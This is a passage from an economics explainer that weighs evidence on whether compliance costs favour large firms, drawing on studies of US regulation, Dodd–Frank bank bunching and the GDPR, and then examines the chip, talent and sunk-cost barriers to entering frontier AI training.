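Lighter enforcement could also produce the rising part. If inspectors rarely visit small companies, some will ignore rules that apply to them and so spend less. Trebbi and colleagues tried to separate this from exemptions by looking at how companies responded when federal agencies changed their rules and when the agencies hired or lost regulatory staff. They classified a task as sensitive to requirements if spending on it mostly followed the rules, and as sensitive to enforcement if spending mostly followed staffing. They could not place about a third of the tasks, and split those evenly between the two groups.

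Spending on tasks sensitive to requirements accounted for 97% of the difference between the smallest companies and those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks sensitive to enforcement was much the same share of wages at every size. Exemptions and lighter rules therefore seem to explain almost all of the rise. Trebbi and colleagues point to specialists to explain the fall among larger companies. The share of compliance work done by people in the occupations most devoted to it almost triples between companies with 50 employees and those with 5,000. A large company can keep a full-time specialist busy, while a smaller one has to give the work to people who know less about it.

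The study covers wages and, in one version, equipment, but not the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a system to follow them. This cost is probably hardest on new companies. The study also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. In industry surveys, these payments make up only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, but a company too small to employ a lawyer may well depend on them more. Companies that never opened have no wages to measure, so regulation could still have kept some companies out even though the smallest existing ones spend little on compliance.

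### Has regulation made large companies more powerful?

In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, by contrast, Singla (2023) estimates that regulation costs small companies an average of $9,093 per employee and large ones $5,246. He also attributes to regulation 31 to 37% of the recent rise in US market power, meaning both market concentration and markups (how far companies' prices exceed their costs).

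Singla took his costs from government documents. When a federal agency issues a major rule, it usually estimates what companies will spend to comply and states whether small companies are covered. Many documents also list the industries affected. Singla used the clearly labeled documents to train software to identify the costs and industries in the rest. He covered environmental, safety and similar rules from 1970 to 2018, but left out financial and antitrust rules, whose costs the agencies don't estimate. For each industry, he added up the annual costs of all the rules to date. By 2018, the total annual cost had grown by almost $1 trillion, or about 5% of the economy.

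He then compared small and large companies in the same state, industry and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small companies and rose by 1.4% at large ones. The gap between companies with fewer than five employees and those with at least 1,000 was 7.7%. Markups rose at the companies that already had the highest markups, but not at the typical company.

Singla calculated the 31 to 37% by multiplying the estimated effect of regulatory costs by how much those costs grew between the first and last five years of his data. This gave the rise in market power expected from higher regulatory costs, which he divided by the actual rise. For instance, if the expected rise were 3.4 points and the actual rise were 10, regulation would explain 34% of it.

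New technology, imports and offshoring might also have helped large companies grow, but Singla responds with several pieces of evidence. Small and large companies were on similar paths before a large increase in regulatory costs and diverged only afterwards. Rules that agencies proposed but never finalized had no effect on concentration. If better technology had caused the rise in concentration, productivity should have risen in the industries that became more concentrated, but from the late 1990s on, greater concentration driven by regulation was associated with lower productivity.

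These are good checks, but they support the claim that regulation had some effect better than the claim that it explains a third of the rise. Comparing companies within an industry removes anything that affects them all equally, but not something that helps large companies more than small ones and arrives at the same time as new rules. The one-third estimate also depends on applying an effect estimated from differences between companies to the whole economy over several decades, when many things besides regulatory costs also grew. By Singla's measure, small companies faced lower costs than large ones until the early 2000s, although market power was already rising by then.

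The cost data are an even bigger problem. Trebbi and colleagues put the total cost of compliance in 2014 at no more than $289 billion, including equipment and tax work. Singla's figure is more than three times as high, even though it leaves out whole fields of regulation. Some of the gap comes from coverage, because Singla counts pollution controls and other machinery that Trebbi and colleagues may miss. Singla also relies on forecasts agencies made when they issued their rules, while Trebbi and colleagues start from the people companies actually employed. The two studies may disagree less about small companies than they seem to, because many federal programs treat a company with 400 employees as small, and Trebbi and colleagues found the heaviest burden near that size.

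Singla also used software to classify the comments that companies submit on proposed rules. Large companies opposed regulation on average, but supported rules that would hurt small companies. This evidence about motive fits Hviid and Olczak's model, in which a company opposes one cost increase and welcomes another.

### Inferring costs from what banks did

Regulators often have to ask the companies they regulate what a rule will cost, and those companies have a reason to exaggerate. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, instead estimated the cost of the Dodd–Frank Act from how banks behaved. The act, passed in 2010 after the 2008 financial crisis, imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests and a limit on debit card fees. Banks with more than $50 billion had to meet further capital and liquidity requirements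 and plan for their own failure.

After the law passed, an unusual number of banks had assets just below its $10 billion or $50 billion threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. Banks had not bunched there before 2010, and they did not bunch below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so the pattern was not just a preference for round numbers.

Bunching can be used to estimate the cost of the rules because banks also lose profit by staying small. The profit a bank gives up by stopping at $10 billion is small if it would otherwise have grown to $10.1 billion, and large if it would have grown to $30 billion. A bank somewhere between these two would do equally well either way, so the profit it would lose by staying small must equal the cost of the extra rules. The more banks bunch below the threshold, the larger this bank would otherwise have grown, and the higher the cost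 must be.

In Alvero and colleagues' model, if T is the threshold and S is the size a bank would choose without the rules, then staying at the threshold costs it this share of its profit:

1 − (T/S) × (1 + ln(S/T)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a threshold of $10 billion, the formula gives:

| Size without the rules | Profit lost by staying at $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.1% |
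| $11 billion | 0.4% |
| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $15 billion | 6.3% |
| $17 billion | 10.0% |

Alvero and colleagues estimated that a bank that would have had about $11 billion in assets could do equally well by crossing the first threshold or staying below it. This implies that crossing it cost 0.41% of annual profit. Crossing the second threshold cost another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, crossing both cost about $4.2 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

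Surveys had produced much higher figures. One by the magazine Bank Director put the cost of the law at 9.9% of profits, and one by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, at 1.8%. If crossing $10 billion had really cost 9.9% of profits, the formula implies that banks as large as $17 billion would have shrunk to avoid the cost. Alvero and colleagues think banks may exaggerate their costs in surveys to win lighter regulation.

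After Congress relaxed many of the requirements in 2018, bunching at $50 billion almost disappeared and the estimated cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half, as one would expect if banks had been avoiding the rules.

The bunching estimate is not directly comparable with the surveys because bunching reveals only the costs that begin at a threshold. It misses the cost of any rules in the law that apply to banks of every size, which bankers answering a survey may have included. The estimate also depends heavily on how much profit a bank gives up by shrinking. In the model, a bank has to pay depositors more and more as it grows, so its last loans earn very little and it loses little profit by giving them up. If instead every dollar of assets were equally profitable, a bank that stayed at $10 billion rather than growing to $11 billion would give up 9% of its profit, and the same bunching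 would imply a cost close to the highest survey figure. That is an extreme case, but Alvero and colleagues' robustness checks concern the distribution of bank sizes, not how profit changes as a bank grows.

The method can also produce large estimates. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied it to the disclosure and governance rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. They estimated the total cost at 4.1% of the median company's market value, but found that rising regulatory costs explained little of the fall in the number of listed companies. The banking result is a reason to distrust an industry's own cost estimates, but it doesn't show how much to reduce them.

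Alvero and colleagues also simulated the effect of the Dodd–Frank Act on competition. The market share of the largest banks grew, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small ones opened. The effect was tiny, with the number of banks falling by only 0.18%.

### Few companies, large budgets

Critics of regulation sometimes overstate how much these studies agree. When companies must follow the same rules, compliance usually takes a larger share of a smaller company's resources, though exemptions can reverse this for the smallest companies. Costs that fall mainly on newcomers can make incumbents richer, and the cement industry is the best example. The size of these effects is still disputed, and the highest estimates depend on agencies' and companies' own forecasts of compliance costs.

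Frontier AI has far fewer companies than most of these industries. The studies by Singla and by Trebbi and colleagues averaged over so many companies that no single one mattered much. With only a handful of developers, the outcome may depend on whether one company has a wealthy backer. Bunching would also be hard to measure, because researchers need many companies to estimate how many there should be on each side of a threshold.

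Headcount is also a less reliable measure of size in AI. Trebbi and colleagues grouped companies by number of employees, and their top group includes every company with more than 4,000. A new AI lab may have a hundred employees and spend more on chips than most companies in that group spend on wages. Its headcount would put it among the companies that exemptions usually protect, but a law based on training compute would not exempt it.

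Because AI has few companies, compliance costs could have either a larger or a smaller effect on competition. Keeping a fifth company out of a market of four matters far more than losing one bank among hundreds, and the cement buyers in Ryan's study paid more because local cement markets are so small. But a new cement company could buy equipment and hire people who knew how to run it. If new AI labs can't get chips or researchers, compliance costs may keep out hardly any that would otherwise have entered. Europe's data protection law is a closer comparison because it applies to technology companies, but very few of those train large models.

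## What did Europe's data protection law do to small technology firms?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union law that limits what organizations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Personal data includes the cookies and internet addresses that websites use to recognize visitors. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis, such as a person's consent, to use that person's data. It must keep the data secure, record how it uses the data, report breaches, and hand over or delete the data on request. Many companies must also appoint a data protection officer.

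Critics of AI rules often cite the GDPR because it is a recent, costly technology law whose clear starting date let economists compare what happened before and after it. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studied the law's effects, said it "benefitted bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones", according to Tech Monitor.

A data protection law could hurt small technology firms in three ways. It creates fixed compliance costs, such as a data protection officer's salary. It may lead business customers to prefer well-known suppliers, because sharing data with a careless one could get them fined. It also directly limits some business models, such as targeted advertising, and a young company that depends on one of these would lose revenue even if compliance cost nothing. Only the fixed compliance costs work as in Hviid and Olczak's model, so evidence of the other two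 effects is little help in predicting what an audit would do to AI companies.

### Why websites kept Google

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors 27,303 popular websites used. Their software visited each site repeatedly from May to December 2018, appearing as a user in France, and logged every outside company the browser contacted.

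The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. Small vendors lost the most. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of all vendors' market shares in percent, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a hundred equal companies. This index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. They based market shares on the number of sites using each vendor because they had no revenue data.

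By the end of 2018, sites were using as many vendors as before and overall concentration had returned to its old level. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the 2023 version of the study, reports that concentration stayed higher only in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. It was still about 6% higher there than before the law, down from 25% in the first week.

Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Sites that made a similar choice between Facebook and another social media service kept Facebook 87% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Concentration fell by 6% among the remaining vendors.

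Economists had suggested that consent rules would favor famous companies because people would more readily agree to share data with a name they knew. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used a known tool for requesting consent with sites that did not. Concentration rose by 18% among sites with the tool and 17% among those without it, so visitors' choices can't explain much of the increase. The websites must have preferred the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues speculate that large vendors offered a better product or better compliance with the law. Convenience is an unlikely reason, since Google and Facebook were more work to keep because they had not joined the industry's shared system for passing on consent.

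This is evidence of a preference for well-known suppliers, which can be explained without fixed costs. The study's theoretical model contains no fixed compliance cost. In the model, the risk of a fine works like a tax on a website's revenue, which reduces what the site will pay for any vendor's services. The vendors with the highest costs per unit of service then drop out first, leaving the cheapest ones with a larger share.

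The large vendors also got a larger share of a smaller market. The proportion of sites using Facebook fell from 50% to 45%. In Hviid and Olczak's model, the survivors gain because a rival leaves, but few vendors left this market. Those that disappeared during 2018 had accounted for only about 2% of the connections between sites and vendors, and newcomers added about as many.

Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the law and only one scan from before the deadline. The initial drop is still convincing, because about three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that websites stopped worrying about fines when regulators didn't impose any on them, but ordinary industry growth would produce a similar pattern. The best evidence for their explanation is that sites whose visitors came mainly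 from countries with lenient regulators returned to their old number of vendors by July, while sites facing strict regulators took until the end of the year.

### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

The effect on mobile apps seems to have been much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when enforcement began. In all, about a third of available apps left the store around that time, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

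The apps that closed mattered little to users, since they had only about 3% of total usage. A developer with an existing app knows what it earns and can close it if it earns less than compliance would cost, but a developer considering a new app has to guess. If nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, a law that halves the number of attempts will also halve the number of successes. This is close to what happened, as the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and usage of new apps fell by 45% relative to the number of Android users. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. This estimate excludes any social value of greater privacy, although new apps did become somewhat less intrusive. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission,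 such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to 44% after the law took effect.

It is unclear how much of this the GDPR caused. In the year after enforcement began, 42% of apps by EU developers closed, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected apps worldwide, but something else could have caused the closures. They point out that Google's purges of rule-breaking apps came well before or well after the spike in closures, and that the number of new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too. The number of new apps began falling before the deadline. Developers may have anticipated the law, but the early decline makes the timing weaker evidence that the GDPR was the cause.

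The study also can't separate fixed costs from limits on the business model. A new app needs more users to pay for itself if compliance costs more or if each user brings in less advertising revenue, so either could explain the observed rise in usage per new app. A survey of 650 German developers suggests that both effects occurred. In it, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge and 48% named additional costs, while 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

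### Fewer deals for young companies

Investors may also respond to a law before a startup has spent anything on compliance. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in European and American technology ventures, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. It found that European ventures had 26% fewer deals a month than the American trend would have predicted, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The shortfall was about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data and 30% for those no more than three years old.

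The comparison group is an advantage over the studies of websites and apps, but it is imperfect. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, European deals would fall and American deals would rise, so the gap between them would exaggerate Europe's loss. Anything else that hurt European ventures in 2018 would also look like an effect of the GDPR.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, dealt with the second problem by adding another comparison. They tested whether the investment gap between data-heavy and data-light industries changed more in Europe than in the United States. A general slump in European investment would affect both kinds of industry, so it would cancel out. They found that in Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19%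 in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to be the only investor. The law may therefore have deprived young companies of experienced foreign investors' help as well as money.

Neither study identifies what put the investors off. Jia suggested higher costs and uncertainty about what counted as compliance and how strictly each country would enforce it. Small companies have particular reason to fear this uncertainty because the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For a company with €2 million in revenue, the maximum is ten times its annual revenue. In practice, regulators have imposed much smaller fines. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, collected 1,730 publicly reported fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000.

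### What compliance cost

The clearest evidence of fixed costs comes from company accounts. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU. They estimated each company's exposure to the law from the share of its industry's output that went to European consumers, then tested whether more exposed companies did worse from 2018 on.

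Among technology companies, greater exposure to the law was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits but no change in sales, which suggests that the law raised costs without driving customers away. Ordinary operating expenses didn't change, but one-off expenses rose by more than 20%. Frey and Presidente take this as a sign of new fixed costs, such as updating computer systems. Wage bills also rose, possibly because companies hired data protection staff. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019, which is consistent with most of the cost being a single investment. Across all industries combined, they found no significant effect on profits.

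The results by company size are less clear than the claim in the article's summary that smaller companies bore the main burden. Small and large companies fared about the same when Frey and Presidente measured size by sales. When they measured it by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small companies, and when they measured it by assets, only small companies had a statistically significant loss. Frey and Presidente urge caution because their data overrepresent large, old and productive companies.

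People still repeat much bigger numbers from an earlier draft. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated that profits fell by 8% on average, and by almost twice that at small technology companies. Frey's remark about bigger companies benefiting dates from this draft. The 2024 version supports a much weaker claim, and Frey and Presidente say in it that they do not necessarily interpret even the smaller effect as causal.

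Demirer and colleagues measured the costs that grow with the amount of data a company holds. They used a large cloud-computing provider's records on about 37,000 companies to compare those operating only in the EU with similar ones operating only in the United States. This is the cleanest comparison in any of the GDPR studies, though it leaves out multinationals. By the second year of enforcement, the EU companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

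In the version they revised in February 2026, they estimate that data must have become 22% more expensive on average to make companies cut back this much. Companies spend much more on computing than on storing data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 3.9%. Both are small parts of most companies' budgets, so total production costs rose by 0.6% in software and less than 0.1% in manufacturing.

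The GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger companies. Demirer and colleagues left fixed costs out of this estimate, because a cost that doesn't depend on the amount of data gives a company no reason to store less. Variable costs can therefore favor large companies too, if they are better at keeping those costs down, so small companies' heavier burden under the GDPR doesn't by itself prove that there was a fixed cost.

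Surveys of companies' total spending produced far higher numbers, from about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. These figures can't be typical, because the law covers more than 20 million companies, and if each had spent $1.7 million, the total would have been $34 trillion, more than the EU produces in a year. The surveys must have reached unusually large or worried companies. Their figures are therefore poor evidence that fixed costs were enormous, even though the largest businesses spent only about 41 times as much as the small ones and are far more than 41 times their size.

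### How far the comparison with AI rules goes

The GDPR applies to companies of any size, as Jiménez Hernández noted in slides on the cloud study, and regulators have used it to fine a restaurant and a jewelry manufacturer. An app developer working alone has to comply from the first user. A compute threshold directly affects almost no small companies, so the 47% fall in new apps is a poor guide to how one would affect startups in general. It would be a better guide if the threshold stayed fixed while training got cheaper, as Ng expects, until ordinary startups had to comply.

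For a new lab that does cross the threshold, the GDPR studies are a weak guide for other reasons. Much of the work the GDPR requires, such as answering requests to delete data, grows with the number of people a company serves. A lab with few customers would have little of this work, but it would need a safety plan or an outside test as soon as it trained a large enough model, perhaps before it had earned anything. But the same fixed cost would be a smaller share of the lab's budget than of an app developer's.

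The other two effects of the GDPR also depend on features that a compute threshold may lack. Websites had a legal reason to choose their vendors carefully, because they could be liable for sharing data with the wrong one. If an AI law puts its duties on developers alone, their customers have less reason to avoid a small lab, though some may still feel safer with a famous one. Limits on personal data also took away the source of revenue for some apps that relied on advertising. A rule that stopped a lab from releasing its model would do the same to the lab, but a duty to publish a safety plan would not.

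The GDPR most closely resembles a law that regulates how companies use AI, which Ng would prefer to rules on training. Like the GDPR, such a law would apply to a startup from its first customer, so what happened to app developers is a stronger argument against Ng's alternative than against a compute threshold.

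## What already keeps new companies out of frontier training?

The developers who withdrew their apps when the GDPR took effect had needed little more than a computer and spare time to start. A company that wants to train a frontier model needs chips, electricity, data and experienced researchers, and it has to pay for most of them before it has anything to sell. A compliance cost adds to these expenses, so its effect depends on how many companies can afford the rest.

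### From one training run to a whole company

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, studied 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. Chips outlast a training run, so the researchers charged each model only for the value its chips lost during the run, which accountants call the amortized cost. They assumed that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because better hardware keeps appearing. Their formula is roughly

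cost of the run = value of the hardware × 0.32 × years of use,

so hardware worth $1 billion that trains a model for three months adds about $80 million to the model's cost.

By this method, the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million including electricity. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The $40 million is a fair measure of what one more model costs a lab that will keep using its chips, but a newcomer that can't rent chips has to pay the $800 million.

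The amortized cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their data end in 2023, so they don't show whether the trend has continued, and the trend covers only the final training run. For four models, including GPT-4, they also estimated the cost of the whole development process. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64% of it, researchers and engineers 29 to 49% (including equity), and electricity 2 to 6%. Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than its share of the cost suggests, because a lab can struggle to get enough of it at one site.

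They left out the cost of data, which is still poorly documented. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but that figure is not a market price for data.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. A lab's research as a whole takes much more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About 10% of that went to the final runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange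 in January 2026. These estimates are rough, and MiniMax's share could be as low as 12% without its video models. But at all three companies, the rest of the computing for research and development cost several times as much as the final runs.

The research group Epoch AI compared the two Chinese companies' spending with Anthropic's, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
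|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic figures are less reliable than the others because they come from press reports of its projections. Research computing was the largest expense at all three companies. The two smaller ones spent about six and twelve times what they earned, so they depended on investors to keep funding their losses.

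Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in those three months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a newcomer would need to train its first model.

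The same source puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the leading system in 2030 will cost $200 billion if the trends it describes continue.

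### People who have done it before

Besides money, a newcomer needs people who know which experiments to run and what to do when a training run worth tens of millions of dollars starts to go wrong. Nobody publishes a count of the people who have led a large training run, but the contributor lists in labs' papers show how small these teams were until recently. OpenAI listed 25 people for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical GPT-4 contributor spent a fifth of a full-time job on the model, which implies the equivalent of fewer than a hundred full-time jobs. Far fewer people than that probably made the main decisions.

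Even early-career researchers are expensive to hire. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Offers to the most senior researchers were reportedly far higher in 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is more than twice the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run. Meta's chief technology officer disputed how common such offers were.

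Established labs can afford to bid high for staff because each employee brings in so much revenue. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any of the large public technology companies. A new lab has no revenue to fund matching offers, so it has to recruit with shares and its founders' reputation.

That has worked for founders whom researchers and investors already knew. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team that included many former colleagues. By July it had raised about $2 billion without releasing a product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised about $3 billion within a year.

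Keeping the team proved harder. Meta hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive in the summer of 2025 and a co-founder of Thinking Machines that October, and two more Thinking Machines co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The shortage of experienced people therefore makes it hard for a new lab both to recruit staff and to keep rivals from hiring them away. It also makes the money these labs raised look less secure, since investors were largely paying for the people.

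Epoch AI calculates that a large data center costs its owner about $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including gradual chip replacement. If Thinking Machines had spent its entire $2 billion on computing at that price, it could have used about 235 megawatts for one year, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### What a lab loses if it fails

A cost is sunk if a company can't recover it by leaving the market. Salaries, electricity and failed experiments are sunk as soon as a lab has paid for them. The lab might recover some of the money by selling its trained model, but it would have to sell quickly, because competitors will soon have a better one.

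Chips are different because many other companies want them. SpaceX, which runs one of the five largest frontier labs, has rented out some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A lab that owned its chips and gave up on frontier training could do the same, and its only loss on them would be depreciation. But if the whole industry ran into trouble at once, the lab would be renting out its chips when demand was low.

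OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware and own very little of it. Renting spares a newcomer the $800 million purchase in the GPT-4 example, but the newcomer must then choose between short-term and multi-year contracts. Anthropic said in its filing that computing power on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than on multi-year deals, and it blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on the short-term contracts. A newcomer that rents by the month will pay more for the same work than an incumbent with a multi-year deal. If the newcomer signs a multi-year deal too, much of the cost becomes hard to escape.

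Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Few suppliers would accept such promises from a startup. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

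Sunk costs discourage newcomers even where no AI law applies, because a newcomer has to expect enough revenue to cover all its costs, including the kind of research its rivals paid for years ago.

### Why a growing market may not have room for more labs

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A lab with more customers can spread that cost over more sales. The same kind of economy of scale makes a fixed compliance cost lighter for large companies. Fixed costs also limit how many companies a market can support. In the kind of market Hviid and Olczak studied, a fixed cost of 6 left room for at most three companies.

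A larger market can support more companies, but not if the fixed cost grows in proportion. Suppose the number of customers in the example quadruples, and gross profits quadruple with it. If the fixed cost stays at 6, the market can support eight companies instead of three. If the fixed cost also quadruples, to 24, the market still supports only three.

In frontier AI, the fixed cost rises as the market grows because labs choose how much to spend. More customers justify spending more on a better model, and a lab that doesn't match its rivals' spending loses customers to them. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), using advertising and research as his main examples. When higher spending makes a product more attractive, a growing market may lead to bigger budgets rather than more companies.

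Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If revenue across the industry kept growing faster than the cost of research, the market could support more labs, though one company's exceptional year is weak evidence that this will happen.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply it more cheaply than several. They expected quite intense competition among models behind the frontier. The second prediction has held up better so far. At the end of 2025, at least five labs had very large amounts of computing power, and none of the five was close to being a monopolist. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI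 had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceX 0.6 million, though the order of the first two is uncertain.

A market with five large companies can still be competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since efficient companies may simply have won more customers. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, which suggests that its customers could go elsewhere.

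Two of the five labs are also new. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and SpaceX's lab began as xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023. So frontier entry has been possible within the past few years, although xAI had the backing of the world's richest man and Anthropic started when a frontier model cost far less to train. Chips are scarce, but a company with enough money can get them, at least in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably not used for frontier AI. Whether money can buy chips matters for Hviid and Olczak's argument, which works best where money is the main obstacle to entry. Chinese labs face a different obstacle, because American export controls limit which chips they can buy at any price.

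### Following costs much less than leading

A new company can enter at the frontier, trying to match or beat the best current models, or as a follower, aiming for roughly what the best models could do some months earlier. The evidence that newcomers can still succeed is much stronger for followers.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model a month before, and such gaps grow daily until the next release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

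Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a delay of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, trailed by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Labs may also have had better models privately before releasing them, so the true gap could be longer than any of these figures.

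Not all open-weight models come from newcomers. Amazon is on Raschka's list, but it is one of the largest companies in the world, so its inclusion is not evidence about startups. Moonshot and Z.ai are better examples. OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 was more than twenty times what Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025, yet Z.ai later built a model that was only months behind in a difficult field. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since then.

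*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, but the leaders also employ excellent researchers and can run more experiments. It could copy the leaders' methods, which is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can also copy, especially from labs that publish their models.

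The follower's best option is distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a lab's computing power several times more effective, but not ten times. The results also get worse as the follower's model gets smaller. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 71.5% on a test of advanced science questions, a fairly large model scored 62.1% and a very small one 33.8%.

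Distillation works only while someone else pays for a stronger model and lets outsiders use it. If the leading labs kept their best models to themselves or a few chosen customers, followers would find it harder to keep up. A follower can overtake the leaders only by doing something they haven't done, which requires the kind of expensive experiments it skipped by following them.

Many customers don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A company can therefore build a real business on models that trail the best ones.

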